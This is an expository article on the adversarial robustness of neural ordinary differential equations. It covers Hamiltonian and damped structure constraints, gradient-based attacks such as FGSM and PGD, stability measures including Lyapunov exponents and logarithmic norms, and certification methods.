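# Adversarial robustness of neural ordinary differential equations and the effect of physical structure constraints

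## What are neural ODEs, physical structure constraints and adversarial inputs?

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a machine-learning model that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The input sets a starting state, a neural network gives the state's rate of change at each moment, and the state at a fixed final time determines the output. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues introduced these models in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018). Mechanics also describes motion with differential equations, so a designer can make a neural ODE follow a physical law, such as conservation of energy or the gradual loss of energy through friction.

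A person who alters an input very slightly, in a carefully chosen direction, can often make a neural network produce a wrong output. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's outputs stay correct under such alterations. A physical law built into a neural ODE restricts how its state can change, and several research groups have argued that this restriction also limits what an attacker can achieve. Whether it does depends a good deal on which law the designer picked and on what the model is for.

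### A differential equation as a network

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, split the model into three parts. In slightly simplified notation they are

$$\xi(0)=\phi(x,\omega),\qquad \frac{d\xi(t)}{dt}=f(\xi(t),t,\theta),\qquad y=\psi(\xi(T),\eta).$$

The input layer $\phi$ turns the data $x$, such as an image, into a starting state $\xi(0)$, which is a list of $n$ numbers. The vector field $f$ assigns each state a velocity that may change with time. The output layer $\psi$ turns the final state $\xi(T)$ into the answer. All three are neural networks, with trainable weights $\omega$, $\theta$ and $\eta$. The flow map is the function that takes $\xi(0)$ to $\xi(T)$. If $f$ is continuous in time, and the velocities at two states never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the states, then each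 starting state has exactly one trajectory and different trajectories never meet.

The idea grew out of residual networks, a common design for deep image classifiers in which every layer adds a learned correction to its own input. Take the differential equation and replace the derivative by the change over a short time $h$, divided by $h$. Rearranging gives

$$\xi_{i+1}=\xi_i+h\,f(\xi_i,t_i,\theta_i),\qquad i=0,1,\dots,N-1,\qquad h=T/N.$$

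This is the forward Euler method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer. With $h=1$, each step is a residual layer, which adds a correction to its input. A network of $N$ such layers takes $N$ Euler steps, and it approaches the differential equation as the steps get smaller and the number of layers grows.

A numerical solver is any procedure that advances the state in small increments like this, and $h$ is its step size. Euler's method evaluates the vector field once per step. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4) evaluates it four times and combines the results, which makes the error per step far smaller. Adaptive solvers choose their step sizes to keep the estimated error within a tolerance. Chen and colleagues replaced six residual blocks in a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with a differential equation and an adaptive solver. The resulting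 network had a test error of 0.42 per cent with 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41 per cent and 0.60 million for the residual network. They also pointed out that changing the tolerance changes the network's behaviour, and that a user could train the model at high accuracy and then run it at lower accuracy. An attacker therefore faces a function that depends on both the equation and its solver.

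### Two uses with opposite requirements

In a classifier, the differential equation is one block among several. *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) places it between a convolutional feature extractor and a fully connected layer that outputs a score for each class. The paper sets the final time to 1 and uses Euler steps of 0.1, so the nominally continuous part of the model consists of ten discrete steps. Time in such a model replaces depth and doesn't correspond to anything outside the model. If someone changes a few pixel values by an amount no viewer would notice, the correct label stays the same, and the output should too.

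In a model of a physical system, the time variable is real time and the state describes something real. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Modeling Socio-Economic Dynamics* (2026) notes that the state can be the observed quantity itself, in that case the share of households with concrete structures, or a hidden state that a readout layer maps to observations. Chen and colleagues built a hidden-state model for irregularly timed data, in which a recurrent network estimates a starting state from the observations and the solver computes the state at any later time. In a physical model, a small change in the starting state should change the prediction exactly as it would change the true system. A pendulum released one degree higher swings differently, so a model that still predicted the old trajectory would be wrong despite being insensitive to the change.

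### Hamiltonian form and the conservation of energy

Physical structure enters most often through Hamiltonian mechanics, William Hamilton's nineteenth-century reformulation of classical mechanics. Take a mass $m$ on a frictionless spring of stiffness $k$. Its state consists of the position $q$, measured from rest, and the momentum $p$. Its energy, as a function of the state, is the Hamiltonian

$$H(q,p)=\tfrac12 kq^2+\frac{p^2}{2m}.$$

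Hamilton's equations derive the motion from this one function:

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}=\frac pm,\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}=-kq.$$

Conservation of energy follows from the chain rule in two lines:

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{dq}{dt}+\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{dp}{dt}$$

$$\phantom{\frac{dH}{dt}}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}-\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}=0.$$

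With $k=m=1$ the quantity $q^2+p^2$ stays constant, and the trajectories are circles in the plane of position and momentum.

For a state $x$ with more coordinates, the same equations can be written as $dx/dt=J\,\nabla H(x)$, where $\nabla H$ is the gradient of $H$ and $J$ is a fixed skew-symmetric matrix ($J^\top=-J$). A vector field written this way has Hamiltonian form. The gradient points in the direction in which the energy $H$ rises fastest, and multiplying it by $J$ gives a direction along which the energy does not change.

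An ordinary neural ODE trained on data from the spring has to learn the two velocities separately, and nothing ties them together. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained such a baseline on 25 noisy trajectories and found that its simulated mass spiralled inward, as if there were friction. Their alternative learns the energy instead of the vector field. A network takes $(q,p)$ and returns a single number $H_\theta(q,p)$. Automatic differentiation, the routine that deep-learning software uses to compute gradients, gives the partial derivatives of that number with respect to $q$ and $p$, and Hamilton's equations turn these into velocities. Training minimises the mismatch with the observed velocities,

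$$\mathcal L=\left\|\frac{\partial H_\theta}{\partial p}-\frac{dq}{dt}\right\|_2+\left\|\frac{\partial H_\theta}{\partial q}+\frac{dp}{dt}\right\|_2 .$$

On the three single-body tasks, a spring and two pendulums, the two networks reached similar losses, but the Hamiltonian network kept the energy far closer to its true value over long simulations. It conserves its own learned $H_\theta$, which was close but not identical to the true energy.

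Part of such an advantage could come from the solver. In *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) ruled this out by giving both models the same data, nearly the same number of parameters (8,577 for the Hamiltonian network and 8,642 for the baseline) and the same RK4 solver with a step of 0.01. Over about 16 swings of a pendulum, averaged over five training runs, the Hamiltonian network's energy error levelled off near 0.0002, while the baseline's kept growing and reached 0.009. The gap therefore comes from learning a scalar energy, although a frictionless pendulum is about the most favourable case for a Hamiltonian network.

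### Damping, and Hamiltonians that change

Real objects lose energy, which the first Hamiltonian networks failed to capture. Greydanus and colleagues trained one on measurements of a real pendulum with slight friction, and the model roughly conserved energy even though the pendulum was losing it. They called this a fundamental limitation, because the architecture builds in a conserved quantity whether or not the data contain one.

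The usual remedy is to subtract a damping matrix. Zakwan and colleagues use

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=(J-R)\,\nabla H,$$

where $R$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. For the spring, setting the momentum entry of $R$ to a friction coefficient $c$ and all other entries to zero gives $dp/dt=-kq-c\,p/m$, the textbook equation for a damped oscillator, and the energy falls at the rate $c\,(p/m)^2$. A port-Hamiltonian system goes one step further and adds external inputs $u$ through a matrix $G$:

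$$\frac{dx}{dt}=(J-R)\,\nabla H+G\,u .$$

A motor that pushes the mass would be such an input. Energy can then leave through $R$ and enter or leave through $G$. There are other ways to model the energy loss. The survey *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that learns the Hamiltonian for the conservative part of the motion and a second scalar function for the friction.

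It is easy to slide from "Hamiltonian" to "energy-conserving", and the two are different properties. *Identifying Physical Law of Hamiltonian Systems via Meta-Learning* (2021) states the condition: the Hamiltonian stays constant along the motion if it does not depend on time. If it does, the chain rule gains a term, and

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial t}-\nabla H^\top R\,\nabla H .$$

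Suppose the spring has no friction but stiffens as it ages, so that $k$ depends on $t$. The motion still has Hamiltonian form at every instant, but the energy changes at the rate $\tfrac12 k'(t)\,q^2$. Zakwan and colleagues omit the $\partial H/\partial t$ term from their energy-loss identity, although their Hamiltonian depends on time. Their conclusion that the system always dissipates energy therefore holds only when the weights are constant.

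Classifiers are where this matters most. Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues (2021), in *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design*, build image classifiers from the equation

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=J(t)\,K(t)^\top\sigma\big(K(t)\,y+b(t)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an activation function such as tanh, and $K$ and $b$ are weights. The equation has Hamiltonian form, and its "energy" is a sum of smooth functions of $K(t)y+b(t)$ that describes no physical object. Each layer has its own $K$ and $b$, hence its own Hamiltonian, and a trained network of this kind conserves nothing from its first layer to its last. A penalty on the difference between the weights of neighbouring layers makes the Hamiltonian change slowly, which is weaker than keeping it fixed. The designers wanted these networks chiefly for ease of training, because the structure prevents the gradients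 from shrinking to zero in deep networks. They also stress that their models differ fundamentally from the networks of Greydanus and colleagues, which go by almost the same name and learn the energies of mechanical systems.

### Hard and soft constraints

All the models above impose their structure as a hard constraint, because the velocity comes from a scalar function through $J$ whatever values the weights take. A soft constraint leaves the network free to represent any motion but adds a term to the loss that penalises violations of the physical law. *Constrained Hamiltonian Systems and Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) reviews work in which a regularisation term pushes a network toward conserving energy while it learns to satisfy Hamilton's equations.

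A penalty measures violations of the physical law only at the points visited during training, so violations can be small on average there and large elsewhere. An attacker chooses the input after training and can search for the points where the law fails. A hard constraint makes the law hold everywhere, at least in the differential equation itself.

The numerical solver can still break energy conservation. For the spring with $k=m=1$, a forward Euler step of size $h$ changes the position to $q+hp$ and the momentum to $p-hq$, so the sum of their squares, and hence the energy, is multiplied by $1+h^2$. With a step of 0.1, the energy grows by one per cent at every step and is 2.7 times its initial value after a hundred steps. Semi-implicit Euler computes the new momentum first and then uses it to update the position, which keeps the spring's energy oscillating within a narrow band. Galimberti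 and colleagues show that forward Euler may similarly introduce an instability into classifiers that the underlying equation does not have, making features grow exponentially with depth. Their semi-implicit version avoids this instability.

Solvers designed for Hamiltonian systems also have conditions that a learned model may not meet. The Störmer–Verlet method's guarantee assumes that the energy splits into one part depending only on $q$ and another depending only on $p$, but a learned $H_\theta$ need not split that way. Kemunto and colleagues tried the method on only one trained network, their pendulum model. Its energy error after 16 swings was 0.0008, larger than with the general-purpose RK4 method.

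### Adversarial perturbations

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case changes that lead a model to a confident wrong answer. The modern formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

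$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is. The number $\varepsilon$ is the budget, and the norm $\|\cdot\|$ fixes how to measure a change against it. The maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, takes the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to a tenth. The Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, limits the square root of the summed squares and allows a few large changes or many small ones. A claim of robustness means little without both the budget and the norm.

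Goodfellow and colleagues found a cheap approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For a small $\delta$ the loss is roughly $L(\theta,x,y)+\delta^\top\nabla_x L$. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, this expression is largest when every entry equals $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, with the sign of the matching entry of the gradient:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

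A single gradient computation is enough. On MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.25$ it drove the error rate of a simple one-layer classifier to 99.9 per cent.

The same reasoning explains why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of equal size, an adversarial change shifts the output by an amount proportional to $n$, because the changes to all the inputs move the output in the same direction. If the signs of the changes are random instead, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift grows only with $\sqrt n$. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the adversarial shift is 28 times the typical random one. Zakwan and colleagues measured accuracy on noisy images, so their results are indirect evidence about accuracy under attack.

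Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step, $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the set. FGSM is the case of one step of full size. The repetition matters because the loss surface bends, and the gradient at the original image soon stops pointing the right way. In the experiments of Yan and colleagues, an ordinary convolutional network trained partly on noisy digits still classified 54.2 per cent of test images correctly under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. Under PGD with the same budget it classified none.

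Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This remains unproven, and a failed attack proves little about a model's robustness, since a stronger one may exist. Robust accuracy, the share of correct answers under a stated attack, is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best attack within the budget. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs.

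Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they assume. A white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and either queries the model or trains a substitute and attacks that instead. Altered inputs that fool the substitute often fool the original model too, because different networks tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples. Black-box attacks are still usually weaker. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples, and the best of these kept 89 per cent accuracy on MNIST against the strongest white-box attacks and 95 per cent against black-box ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 46 and 64 per cent.

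### An attack as a change of initial condition

When an attacker changes the input of a neural ODE from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the input layer produces a slightly different starting state. The vector field, the weights and the final time stay the same. The attack succeeds if the trajectory from the new starting state ends on the wrong side of a boundary between classes.

The attacker can even find the best direction with the calculation that trains the model. Chen and colleagues compute gradients by solving a second differential equation backward in time for the quantity $a(t)=\partial L/\partial\xi(t)$,

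$$\frac{da}{dt}=-a^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial\xi}.$$

The adjoint state at time 0 is the gradient of the loss with respect to the starting state. Applying the chain rule once more, through the input layer, gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, which FGSM and PGD require.

Stability theory studies how far apart two solutions of a differential equation drift when they start close together. Researchers applied these ideas to neural networks before the term "neural ODE" was current. *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) analysed residual networks as differential equations, argued that their forward pass can be unstable, and proposed designs inspired by Hamiltonian systems. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) described unstable networks as highly sensitive to disturbances such as image noise and adversarial attacks. In *Deep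 Neural Networks Motivated by Partial Differential Equations* (2018), stability requires that the effect of a perturbation have a bound that does not grow with the final time $T$.

The argument for Hamiltonian structure depends on how the gap between two nearby trajectories changes over time. If the gap behaves like $e^{\lambda t}$, a positive $\lambda$ amplifies every small disturbance, while a negative $\lambda$ shrinks it. But *Reversible Architectures* points out that a negative $\lambda$ also shrinks the differences between inputs that a classifier needs to tell the classes apart. Hamiltonian structure is meant to provide the case in between, where gaps neither grow nor decay. For example, two masses on a frictionless spring that start close together stay close forever.

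Galimberti, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2021), in *A unified framework for Hamiltonian deep neural networks*, claim that this in-between property, marginal stability, guarantees reduced sensitivity to adversarial attacks, and they cite the 2017 stability analysis as support. The eigenvalue condition behind the property is exact only for a linear system with constant coefficients. Galimberti et al. note that it carries over to changing coefficients only under further assumptions, including that the coefficients change slowly enough. In addition, a bound on the differential equation limits only how much a change in the starting state can grow. The attacker's budget applies to the pixels, and a convolutional input layer can enlarge the change before the equation acts on it.

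## How is a model's sensitivity to a changed input measured?

Each of the three parts of a neural ODE classifier can enlarge or shrink a change to the input. Physical structure constraints apply to the differential equation, so most theoretical work measures how much the change grows there. Experimenters more often count the whole model's mistakes without measuring each part. A model can make many mistakes despite low growth in the equation, or few mistakes under one attack despite high growth.

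### The growth of a small gap

Take a trajectory $\xi(t)$ and a second one that starts a small distance away, at $\xi(0)+v(0)$. The gap $v(t)$ changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two velocities:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=f(\xi+v,t)-f(\xi,t)=Df(\xi(t),t)\,v+\text{terms of order }\|v\|^2 .$$

Here $Df$ is the Jacobian of the vector field, the matrix of its partial derivatives with respect to the state coordinates. When the gap is small, the leftover terms are negligible, and dropping them gives the linearised equation $dv/dt=Df\,v$.

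In a linear equation, doubling the initial gap doubles the final one, and a single matrix covers every direction. Let $Y(t)$ solve

$$\frac{dY}{dt}=Df(\xi(t),t)\,Y,\qquad Y(0)=I .$$

Then $v(T)=Y(T)\,v(0)$, and $Y(T)$ is the Jacobian of the flow map at the starting state $\xi(0)$. This Jacobian depends on the whole trajectory, so each input has its own. For a discrete network built from Euler steps, the chain rule gives the exact Jacobian as the product of the matrices $I+h\,Df$, one for each step.

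The matrix $Y(T)$ turns a small ball of possible changes into an ellipsoid. Its singular values are the factors by which the ball stretches or shrinks along the ellipsoid's axes, and the largest,

$$\sigma_{\max}=\max_{\|v\|=1}\|Y(T)\,v\|,$$

is the worst-case amplification. An attacker who wanted only to move the final state as far as possible would push in the direction that attains this maximum. Most attackers want to cross a class boundary, which may lie in another direction.

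The finite-time Lyapunov exponent expresses the same number as an average rate of growth:

$$\lambda(T,\xi(0))=\frac1T\ln\sigma_{\max}.$$

A positive exponent means that some small change has grown by time $T$, and a negative one means that every small change has shrunk. The exponent should be reported with $T$, because a value of 0.5 means growth by a factor of 1.6 at time 1 and by a factor of 148 at time 10. The exponent also varies between inputs. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* that the average over inputs can be zero while some inputs have large positive exponents.

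*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) connects the exponent to adversarial attacks. Kuehn and Wöhrer trained two differently built neural ODEs to separate two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, ran them with Euler steps of 0.1 up to time 10, and computed the exponent on a grid of starting points. In both models, the large exponents formed a narrow ridge along the boundary between the classes. The models classify by pushing the two classes in opposite directions, so points on either side of the boundary end up far apart no matter how close they started. An attack on an input near the boundary exploits this growth in distance, so Kuehn and Wöhrer treat the exponent as a local indicator of vulnerability.

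The ridge and the boundary did not coincide completely, because the exponent leaves out the output layer. This omission matters more in comparisons between models. If one model's final states are half the size of another's and its output weights are twice as large, the two make identical predictions, yet the first has the smaller exponent. Something similar happened when Kuehn and Wöhrer penalised large exponents over the whole time interval. In one model the exponents fell almost everywhere, but the output layer compensated and the class regions hardly changed. They report no accuracy under attack, so the link between the exponent and vulnerability is supported only by the derivation and by pictures from a two-dimensional problem.

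### Bounds that hold for every input

The Jacobian of the flow map describes one input and very small changes. A guarantee has to cover all inputs and every change within the budget. The usual tool is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|F(x)-F(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|\quad\text{for all }x,y .$$

For a flow map, $L$ is the largest worst-case amplification over all starting states. Nobody can check every state, so researchers derive an upper bound on $L$ from the vector field.

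If the vector field has Lipschitz constant $K$, Grönwall's inequality limits the growth of the gap between two trajectories to a factor of $e^{KT}$ over time $T$. *Ortho-ODE* (2023) uses this inequality to argue that limiting $K$ makes a neural ODE more robust. The bound always holds, but it is very loose because it treats every difference in velocity as if it drove the trajectories apart. On the frictionless spring with $k=m=1$, two trajectories always stay the same distance apart, but $K=1$, so the bound grows as $e^T$.

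The logarithmic norm takes direction into account. Only the part of the relative velocity that points along the gap can change the gap's length:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\|v\|^2=v^\top Df\,v=v^\top\,\frac{Df+Df^\top}{2}\,v\le\mu_2(Df)\,\|v\|^2 .$$

In the Euclidean norm, the logarithmic norm $\mu_2(A)$ of a matrix $A$ is the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part $(A+A^\top)/2$. *Incremental stability in $p=1$ and $p=\infty$* (2026) gives the definition for a general norm,

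$$\mu(A)=\lim_{h\to0^+}\frac{\|I+hA\|-1}{h}.$$

If $\mu(Df)$ never exceeds some number $\mu$, at any state or time, then any two trajectories satisfy

$$\|\xi_1(T)-\xi_2(T)\|\le e^{\mu T}\,\|\xi_1(0)-\xi_2(0)\| .$$

This bound holds for large gaps as well as small ones. If $\mu$ is negative, all trajectories approach each other exponentially fast, which is called contraction, and if $\mu=0$, no gap grows. For the spring with $k=m=1$, the symmetric part is zero, so the bound is exact.

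*Contractivity of neural ODEs* (Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues, 2024) computes $\mu$ for the vector field $\sigma(A\xi+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. The Jacobian of this field is $DA$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the slopes of $\sigma$ at the current state. If those slopes lie between $m$ and 1, the worst case is the largest value of $\mu_2(DA)$ over all diagonal matrices $D$ with entries in that range. Finding it requires a dedicated optimisation algorithm. When the weights change with time, the integral of the logarithmic norm replaces $\mu T$ in the exponent.

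*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) recommends a moderate growth factor above 1 for classifiers, because insisting on contraction can greatly reduce accuracy. Ordinary training does not keep the growth factor moderate. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) reports a trained classifier with $\mu\approx4.65$ and a final time of 1, which allows growth by a factor of $e^{4.65}\approx104.6$ in the differential equation alone. The paper concludes that the network can greatly amplify some perturbations. The bound permits such amplification but does not prove it, since the true amplification may be much smaller.

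### A stable system that amplifies

The gap between bound and truth is easy to see in a system small enough to solve by hand:

$$\frac{d\xi}{dt}=A\xi,\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}-1&10\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of $A$ are $-1$, so every trajectory eventually decays to the origin, and the equilibrium there is asymptotically stable. The Jacobian of the flow map is the same for every starting state:

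$$Y(T)=e^{-T}\begin{pmatrix}1&10T\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Start with a gap of length 1 along the second coordinate. At time 1 it has become $e^{-1}(10,1)$, or about $(3.68,\,0.37)$. The second coordinate feeds the first ten times faster than either one decays, so the gap grows almost fourfold before the decay wins. The exact worst-case amplification is

$$\sigma_{\max}=e^{-T}\left(5T+\sqrt{25T^2+1}\right).$$

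The symmetric part of $A$ has eigenvalues 4 and $-6$, so the logarithmic norm is 4. The Lipschitz constant of the vector field is about 10.1.

| Time | Worst-case amplification | Finite-time exponent | Logarithmic-norm bound | Grönwall bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 3.81 | 1.49 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 1.31 | 54.6 | about 24,300 |
| 5 | 0.34 | −0.22 | about 490 million | about $8.5\times10^{21}$ |

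The amplification peaks just before time 1 and stays above 1 until about time 3.6. If a classifier read its answer at time 1, the stable equilibrium would give it no protection against this growth, but by time 5 every change would have shrunk to about a third of its original size or less. Because a neural ODE stops at a fixed time, a proof of asymptotic stability doesn't settle the main question of how much a change to the input has grown or shrunk by then.

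The logarithmic-norm bound is nearly exact at time 0.1 because, for a linear system, the logarithmic norm equals the fastest rate at which any gap can initially grow, as *Unstable modes in projection-based reduced-order models* (2018) explains. The bound assumes that this rate continues, but the gap soon turns away from the direction of fastest growth. Over long times, the eigenvalues determine the growth rate, as *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) notes. The logarithmic norm and the eigenvalues can disagree in less contrived systems too. *Topological resilience in non-normal networked systems* (2017) compares two matrices whose eigenvalues imply the same long-run decay rate. Their logarithmic norms are $-0.79$ and 3.52, and only the system with the positive value can amplify a gap at first.

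Eigenvalues are even less reliable when the Jacobian changes along the trajectory, as it does in almost any neural ODE. Guglielmi and colleagues warn that a perturbation may never decay, even if the eigenvalues have negative real parts at every instant.

The value of the logarithmic norm depends on the norm used to measure length. *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* (2024) uses weighted norms, which count some coordinates more heavily than others. If the length of $(\xi_1,\xi_2)$ in the example is measured as $\sqrt{(\xi_1/10)^2+\xi_2^2}$, the logarithmic norm drops from 4 to $-0.5$, and the system contracts from the start in this norm. An attacker's budget is still measured in the original norm, and converting between the two can multiply the bound by as much as 10. The bound becomes $10\,e^{-0.5T}$, which is 6.1 at time 1 and 0.82 at time 5,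 compared with 54.6 and 490 million when the original norm is used throughout. A claim that a model is contractive should therefore state the norm and the conversion factor.

### Noise, attacks and certificates

Experimenters usually start with the trained classifier's answers. The test that needs the least computation adds random noise to the inputs and records the accuracy, which measures an average response. For a random direction in $n$ dimensions, the mean squared amplification is the average of the $n$ squared singular values. Suppose a flow map on 784 coordinates stretches one direction tenfold and leaves the other 783 unchanged. The root-mean-square growth of random changes is then about 6 per cent, while an attacker who finds the stretched direction can make a change grow tenfold.

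Accuracy under noise measures how well a model handles problems such as a grainy camera, not its adversarial robustness. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026) cites a case from earlier work on neural operators, which are networks that replace numerical solvers of partial differential equations. In that case, attacks succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time, while random changes of the same size almost never did.

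Robust accuracy under a named attack comes closer to the worst case, but it is too high if the attack is weak or if the model's gradients are misleading to gradient-based attacks, which is called gradient masking. Testing a range of budgets helps to reveal these failures. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a maximum-norm budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. If the measured accuracy remains high at that budget, the attack has failed.

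Sensitivity can be measured for each input as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes a correct answer wrong. This measure does not require choosing a limit on the perturbation size (a budget) in advance. An attack such as DeepFool, which looks for a nearby class boundary, finds a small perturbation but does not prove that no smaller one exists, so the size it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum.

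A certified radius is a distance from an input within which the model's answer is proven not to change. This radius is a lower limit, and the smallest answer-changing perturbation found by an attack is an upper limit, on the true distance to the decision boundary. Computing this distance exactly is NP-complete for neural networks, according to *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022), so no efficient general method is known. The survey also notes that quick estimates of the radius, such as the CLEVER score, are not certificates.

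A Lipschitz constant gives a certificate in two steps. Let $L$ be the constant of the whole classifier, from pixels to class scores, and let $m$ be the lead of the top score over the runner-up. A change of Euclidean length $r$ moves the list of scores by at most $Lr$, so it can reduce the lead by at most $\sqrt2\,Lr$. The answer cannot change while

$$r<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

*Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) builds residual networks with a Lipschitz constant $L$ of at most 1, based on an inequality that links $L$ to robustness. For a neural ODE, $L$ is at most the product of the constants of the input layer, the flow map and the output layer. Overestimating the flow map's constant therefore raises the bound on $L$ by the same factor. In the example above, using 54.6 instead of 3.7 would make the certified radius about fifteen times smaller than necessary.

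Randomised smoothing avoids the Lipschitz constant altogether. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to the input many times and returns the most frequent answer. If the leading class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, then *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that no change with Euclidean length below

$$R=\frac s2\big(z(p_A)-z(p_B)\big)$$

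can alter the result, where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $s=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.32. The probabilities have to come from sampling, so the certificate is statistical. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes a standard setting with 100,000 noisy copies per image and a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate. The method abstains when it cannot establish that the leading class has a probability above one half.

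A Euclidean radius of 0.32 allows a shift of about 0.011 if all 784 pixels of an MNIST image change equally, so the certificate covers only a tiny maximum-norm budget. Smoothing's guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the underlying network. Smoothing works with any classifier, so a large radius is not evidence that a neural ODE's physical structure helped. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) addresses the harder task of certifying the neural ODE itself.

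### When the output should move

None of these scores carries over unchanged to a model of physical motion, where the right answer changes with the input. Sun (2025, revised 2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, makes this argument for neural operators and extends it to any problem in which a trusted solver can compute the true output for a changed input. Let $F$ be the model's map from the starting state to the final state, and $G$ the true system's. After a change $\delta$, the excess response is

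$$\big[F(x+\delta)-F(x)\big]-\big[G(x+\delta)-G(x)\big]\approx\big(DF(x)-DG(x)\big)\,\delta .$$

The largest singular value of $DF-DG$ is the model's excess sensitivity in the worst direction. It can be small while $DF$ and $DG$ are both large.

Ranking models by their own sensitivity can select the wrong one. Suppose the two-dimensional system above is the real one, and two models predict its state at time 1. The first has learned a 0 where the matrix has a 10. It shrinks every gap to 37 per cent of its length and so appears ten times more robust than the real system, but its excess sensitivity is 3.7 because it misses nearly all of the true response. The second has learned an 11. It amplifies by 4.1, more than the real system does, but its excess sensitivity is only 0.37.

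The same mistake can occur in the choice of the attacker's objective. Some attacks search for the altered input whose prediction is furthest from the model's earlier prediction, or from the true solution for the unaltered input. Sun points out that even a perfect model can score badly on both measures, because the true solution also changes with the input. The distance between the model's prediction $F(x+\delta)$ and the true solution $G(x+\delta)$ is zero for a perfect model whatever the change, but computing it requires running the solver again for every altered input.

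That distance combines the excess response with the error $e=F(x)-G(x)$ that the model makes before any attack. A small perturbation does the most damage by adding to this existing error, which grows fastest in the direction $(DF-DG)^\top e$. In Sun's experiments, the damage from actual attacks followed the length of this vector more closely than it followed the largest singular value of $DF-DG$.

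Roy and colleagues also measure an attacked model's error against the solver's solution for the altered input. They attribute the models' failures to a sensitivity mismatch, in which the network amplifies changes that the physical equation would keep small. They assume that a well-posed equation, one whose solution depends continuously on its data, must respond only slightly to a small change. Continuity guarantees that the response shrinks to zero as the change does, but it doesn't limit how much the equation can amplify a given change. The assumption is reasonable for their test case, a fluid equation with strong viscosity, but would fail for a chaotic system.

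Researchers usually compute two more scores for models of mechanical systems. The trajectory error is the distance $\|\hat x(t)-x(t)\|$ between the predicted and true states. The energy error is $|H(\hat x(t))-H(x(t))|$, where $H$ is the true Hamiltonian, not the learned one. When the test perturbs the starting state, both trajectories must start from the perturbed state, because a pendulum released from higher up has more energy.

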